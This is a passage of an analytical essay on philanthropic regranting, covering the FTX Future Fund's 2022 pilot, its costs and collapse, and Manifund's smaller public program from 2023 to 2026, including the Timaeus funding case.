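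In 2023, when Manifund began its own program with unpaid regrantors, Chen wrote that the Future Fund's pay scheme "may have had bad incentives + optics". He did not elaborate, but he could have meant any of the incentive problems described above. The scheme would also have been awkward to explain, since anonymous people were being paid undisclosed sums to give away a billionaire's money, sometimes to people they knew.

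Chen was unsure what would work better, and wondered whether to pay per grant, by the hour or by commission. Gooen thought regrantors should be paid as budgets grew, because the work is hard and some people could not afford to do it unpaid. He imagined a market in which regrantors set their own fees and donors considered those fees when choosing whom to back.

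## What the trial showed and what later programs changed (June 2022 to 2026)

The Future Fund published its only detailed review of regranting on 30 June 2022, four months after the pilot began. Beckstead and colleagues called regranting the model they were "currently most excited about" and guessed that it should continue in some form. Most of the grants were weeks or months old, so the review is better evidence of how regrantors chose projects than of what those projects achieved.

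### Regranting beside the fund's other methods

By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31 million | $26–27 million | $73 million |
| Average | About $185,000 | About $385,000 | About $2.9 million |
| Under $50,000 | 110 grants | 6 grants | 3 grants |
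| $500,000 or more | 11 grants, $23 million | 14 grants, $15 million | 16 grants, $71 million |
| Artificial intelligence | 60 grants, $11 million | 15 grants, $5 million | 1 grant, $5 million |
| Biological risk and recovery from catastrophe | 11 grants, $1 million | 16 grants, $12 million | 3 grants, $18 million |

More than half of the money went to staff-led grants, which the staff did not regard as a test of a funding method. The largest was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that would choose the final recipients itself. Beckstead and colleagues described this grant as another experiment with regranting. Including it would raise the amount they had delegated by almost half.

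Regrantors made nearly all of the fund's small grants and 60 of its 76 AI grants, but they directed only $1 million of the $30 million for biological risk. Biology may need larger grants, since a vaccine trial costs far more than a student's summer of AI research. Regrantors may also have known more people in AI. The open call did better in biology, where it brought in proposals for protective equipment and for sterilizing pathogens. An open call can reach fields where a funder's contacts know few people, so the two methods may work best together.

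The staff had hoped the open call would also attract founders from outside EA, such as technology entrepreneurs who had read about existential risk. But most of the applications that interested them came from people already in EA or working on the fund's priorities. A commenter called Locke_USA doubted that much could be concluded from this, because three weeks is a short time for someone with a full-time job to come up with a fundable project. Another commenter, Minh Nguyen, had connections to both EA and cryptocurrency but did not hear of the fund until mid-April, after the deadline.

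### The cost in time

The staff spent less than half as much time per dollar on regranting as on the open call. The two methods distributed similar sums, but regrantors made more than twice as many grants, so each grant took less than a quarter as much staff time. Beckstead and colleagues expected regranting to become more efficient, because much of the time had gone into designing the program.

The open call took a lot of staff time because the fund had to go through more than 1,700 applications to find 69 worth funding. Staff rejected most of them quickly but argued at length over borderline cases. First reviewers gave a fifth of the applications at least 6 out of 10, and the fund supported 18% of those, or about 60 projects. Rejecting everything below 6 after one reading could therefore have saved some staff time, and the fund would have missed fewer than ten of the 69 projects it supported.

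Regranting's advantage per dollar also depends heavily on 11 large grants, which made up about three-quarters of the money. Excluding grants of $500,000 or more, regranting accounted for about $9 million and the open call for about $12 million. Most of the advantage per dollar could disappear in that comparison, although regranting would still have a large advantage per grant.

The per-dollar figure covers only the fund's own team. The staff also estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per unit of time as the open call. Dominik Peters asked in a comment whether this included regrantors' time, and nobody from the fund answered. Leaving out regrantors' time could matter a great deal. Manifund later looked for regrantors who would spend at least five hours a month, and a hundred of them would together work 500 hours a month, about as much as three full-time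 employees.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Peters that a fair comparison would be hard in any case, because an open call takes more of applicants' time. Of the 1,700 applications, 96% received no funding. If each application took a day to write, applicants spent about seven working years in total.

### The limits of the staff's estimates

The argument that regrantors were more useful for finding projects than for judging them rests on the staff's estimates that most regrants were new to them and that they would probably have made about 80% by value anyway. However, the first estimate is a share of grants and the second is a share of dollars, so they may describe largely different projects. The 110 small grants were a majority of the regrants but totaled only about $2 million. The staff may have been unaware of most of those and still have known most of the organizations that received large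 sums. The large regrants included $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a long-established policy organization, and $2 million to launch the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting. The fund did not report how much of the money went to projects that were new to its staff, which would have been a better measure of what regrantors found.

Beckstead and colleagues offered the 80% figure as a sign that regrantors were not wasting money, but it is one only if the staff's own judgment was good. The program was supposed to correct the staff's blind spots, and it would have corrected none if they had agreed with every regrant. The remaining 20% could have contained the program's worst grants or its most valuable ones, and nobody could tell which in June 2022.

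### Ways to measure the results

Parker Whitfill's suggestion about selecting regrantors at random was one of three proposals for measuring what grants achieved. Another was to score applications and compare projects just above the funding cutoff with those just below it, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. If the cutoff were 7 out of 10, a project scoring 7.1 would differ little from one scoring 6.9 except that it got the money, so a later gap between the two groups would show the effect of funding. The fund could not have applied this design directly to the open call's first scores, because it had no firm cutoff and turned down more than 80% of the applications that scored 6 or higher.

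Whitfill also proposed approving some grants at random. This would give the clearest comparison, but the fund would have to refuse projects it wanted to support. This drawback would be smallest for borderline applications, which the staff were unsure about. A lottery would also have spared them many of the arguments that made the open call so slow.

Small samples would limit all three methods. If one grant in 50 produces most of the benefit, a group of 168 contains only three or four such grants, and chance could easily determine which regrantor or method appears most successful.

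The staff planned to review the process and the quality of the grants more systematically in October. They were also working on a standard way to estimate cost-effectiveness. The fund closed without publishing the results of either.

### The end of the program

The team resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead and colleagues wrote in their statement that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for the fund. They expected many promised grants to go unpaid. Regrantors could not cover these grants from their budgets, because the fund had always held the money.

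Grantees who had been paid faced possible clawback, in which a bankrupt company's estate demands the return of payments made before the collapse. Molly, in *FTX Examiner Report*, quoted a court-appointed examiner's finding that the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. That sum covers donations from the whole FTX group. The estate's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest were not worth the expense of recovering, but Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters. About two-thirds of the regrants made by mid-June were below that size, and many had gone to individuals who needed the money to live on.

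The deadline for claims passed in November 2024, as Molly explained in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, except for recipients whom the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend it. A commenter in New Zealand planned to wait until that country's six-year limit had passed, to be certain. Another, whose grant was probably too small for the estate to pursue, gave the full amount to charity after the deadline.

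### How much regrantors gave away

When Manifund started its own program in 2023, it wrote that the Future Fund had distributed about $100 million through regranting. That is probably what the fund set aside, not what it spent. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), an article on a cryptocurrency news site, reported from the fund's own figures that regrantors had committed more than $50 million by 1 September 2022, and the staff more than $160 million. To reach $100 million, regrantors would have had to commit almost as much in the trial's last weeks as in the previous six months.

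Fortune put the fund's total at $160 million on the same date, a figure that may leave out the regrants. The June figures fit ChainCatcher's version better. Staff-led grants and the open call already totaled about $100 million by mid-June, and staff expected to grant another $25 million soon. If the $160 million had included $50 million from regrantors, the fund's other giving would have grown by only about $10 million over the summer.

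The public grant lists do not resolve the question. In *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, Smith (2022) asked where to find them after the fund's database went offline, and suspected that the archived copies were incomplete. Marcus Abramovitch, who later became a Manifund regrantor, believed the list was complete and calculated that its grants totaled $132.7 million. That is far below $210 million, so the list was probably incomplete.

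### Manifund's smaller, public version

Manifund launched its program in July 2023 with about $2 million, of which $1.5 million came from an anonymous donor. The 14 regrantors had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 and worked unpaid. The donor nominated those with the largest budgets, and Manifund's team chose those with the smallest. Like the Future Fund, Manifund screened each grant. Its staff checked that the grant was legitimate, legal and consistent with the charity's mission.

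Manifund published each grant with the regrantor's name and reasons, and advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. Any donor could add money to the budget of a regrantor they trusted, and anyone could post a project on the site for regrantors to consider. This gave people who didn't know a regrantor a permanent way to apply, which the Future Fund's program had lacked after its open call closed. After commenters raised the issue, Manifund's founders agreed that too many regrantors came from the San Francisco Bay Area.

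Joel Becker, who had a $50,000 budget that year, is one of the few regrantors to have written about the experience in detail, in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He had expected his unusually large professional network to be his main advantage, but only one of his eight grants came from asking people in it for recommendations, and only one from private knowledge he would have had anyway. One explanation he offered was that people did not bring him ideas for new organizations because part of $50,000 was too little to start one. Even so, three of the recipients asked for money only because of him. His account suggests that encouraging people to apply can matter more than knowing about them in advance.

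Becker also found that public write-ups made him more careful, because he did not want to look foolish in front of colleagues. The Future Fund gave up this benefit by keeping its regrantors' names private.

He worried that regranting would become less effective as budgets grew. One person hears about a limited number of projects, so a regrantor's first grants may look unusually good and later ones may be worse. The same problem affects the Future Fund's June review, which covered only the first few months. This possible decline is a reason to add regrantors instead of enlarging budgets. Manifund has similarly argued that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000.

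### The case of Timaeus

Manifund's main example of success is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave it about $143,000 in 2023, its first funding. One of them, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, and so had the kind of private knowledge that regranting is meant to use. But two of the others gave partly because of Hubinger's endorsement, according to Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting*, so the four grants were not independent judgments.

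In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, a new organization that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats the early grants like shares in a startup. It credits 20% of the $160 million, or $32 million, to Timaeus and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, for a return of about 53 times. At that rate the original $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting to date.

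The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Only $108 million of the grant is guaranteed, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Counting only the guaranteed part reduces the return to 36 times and the value to just under $5.2 million, so this one investment would no longer quite pay for the whole program. The 20% share is also a guess. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes Resolution as led by Geoffrey Irving, who did not come from Timaeus.

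The calculation also leaves out dilution, the shrinking of early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold a new 20% stake in each of the three years from 2023 to 2026, the first investors would have kept about half of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51) and made about 27 times their investment.

A more basic difficulty is that a later grant is a cost to the funder that makes it. A grant from Coefficient Giving shows that it thinks the work is promising, but the benefit depends on what the research achieves. Early funders also deserve credit only for what would not have happened without them. In an earlier review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund employee Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway and credited the regrants with getting it started several months sooner. Hoogland agreed that they had sped up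 the start by months, but was also "pretty sure" that the public support had helped to secure later grants.

Manifund published both accounts while asking for donations, and it picked Timaeus from about 200 projects after seeing how they turned out. Looking for the biggest winner is reasonable if a few grants produce most of the value, as Manifund believes. Its other examples include $7,200 for Robert Long's research on AI consciousness. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is a weaker example because, as Manifund acknowledged, it already had $2 million from other funders when regrantors gave it $335,000.

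### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25 million and gave most regrantors at least $100,000 each. It asked for grants that were local, small and fast, and was less interested in organizations that had already raised $1 million. It mostly avoided inviting people who had other ways to direct money.

Regrantors made 146 grants in that cycle, averaging about $14,000, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The second-largest total, $150,000, went to Lyptus Research, an early-stage AI safety group in Sydney, but the largest and third-largest went to well-known organizations. Five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how to prepare for superintelligent AI, and four gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. The Future Fund's staff had given Lightcone $2 million in 2022 without regrantors' help. Two of Lightcone's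 four regrantors wrote that it had trouble getting money from the usual funders. That is a good reason to support it, but funders already knew about it. Another of the four, Marius Hobbhahn, gave it about half of his remaining budget but noted that it was not the kind of project he had meant to fund.

By June 2026, Manifund's 22 regrantors had given away $5.1 million over three years, about a tenth of what the Future Fund's regrantors committed in six months. The program is also much smaller than Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, which listed $324.3 million in grants for 2025, according to Manifund (2026). It therefore provides little evidence about whether regranting works at the scale the Future Fund had in mind. Regranting may also lose some of its speed advantage, since Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations. But the method has spread a little, and Resolution's grant includes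 a small regranting budget.

For 2026, Manifund sought between $2 million and $5 million. With the larger sum, it would give about 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and try out 20 more with $50,000 each. It also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to donate through its system, partly because it expected employees of AI companies to have more money to give. Manifund helps these self-funded regrantors with contracts and payments, but no one is delegating to them because they are spending their own money.

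By September, Manifund had published a list of people it hoped to recruit, including Aschenbrenner, who had already been a Manifund regrantor, and Balwit, by then chief of staff at Anthropic. Linchuan Zhang was also listed, partly because of his early investment in Manifold Markets for the Future Fund. Many of those listed had agreed to take part, but Manifund still had to raise money for their budgets.
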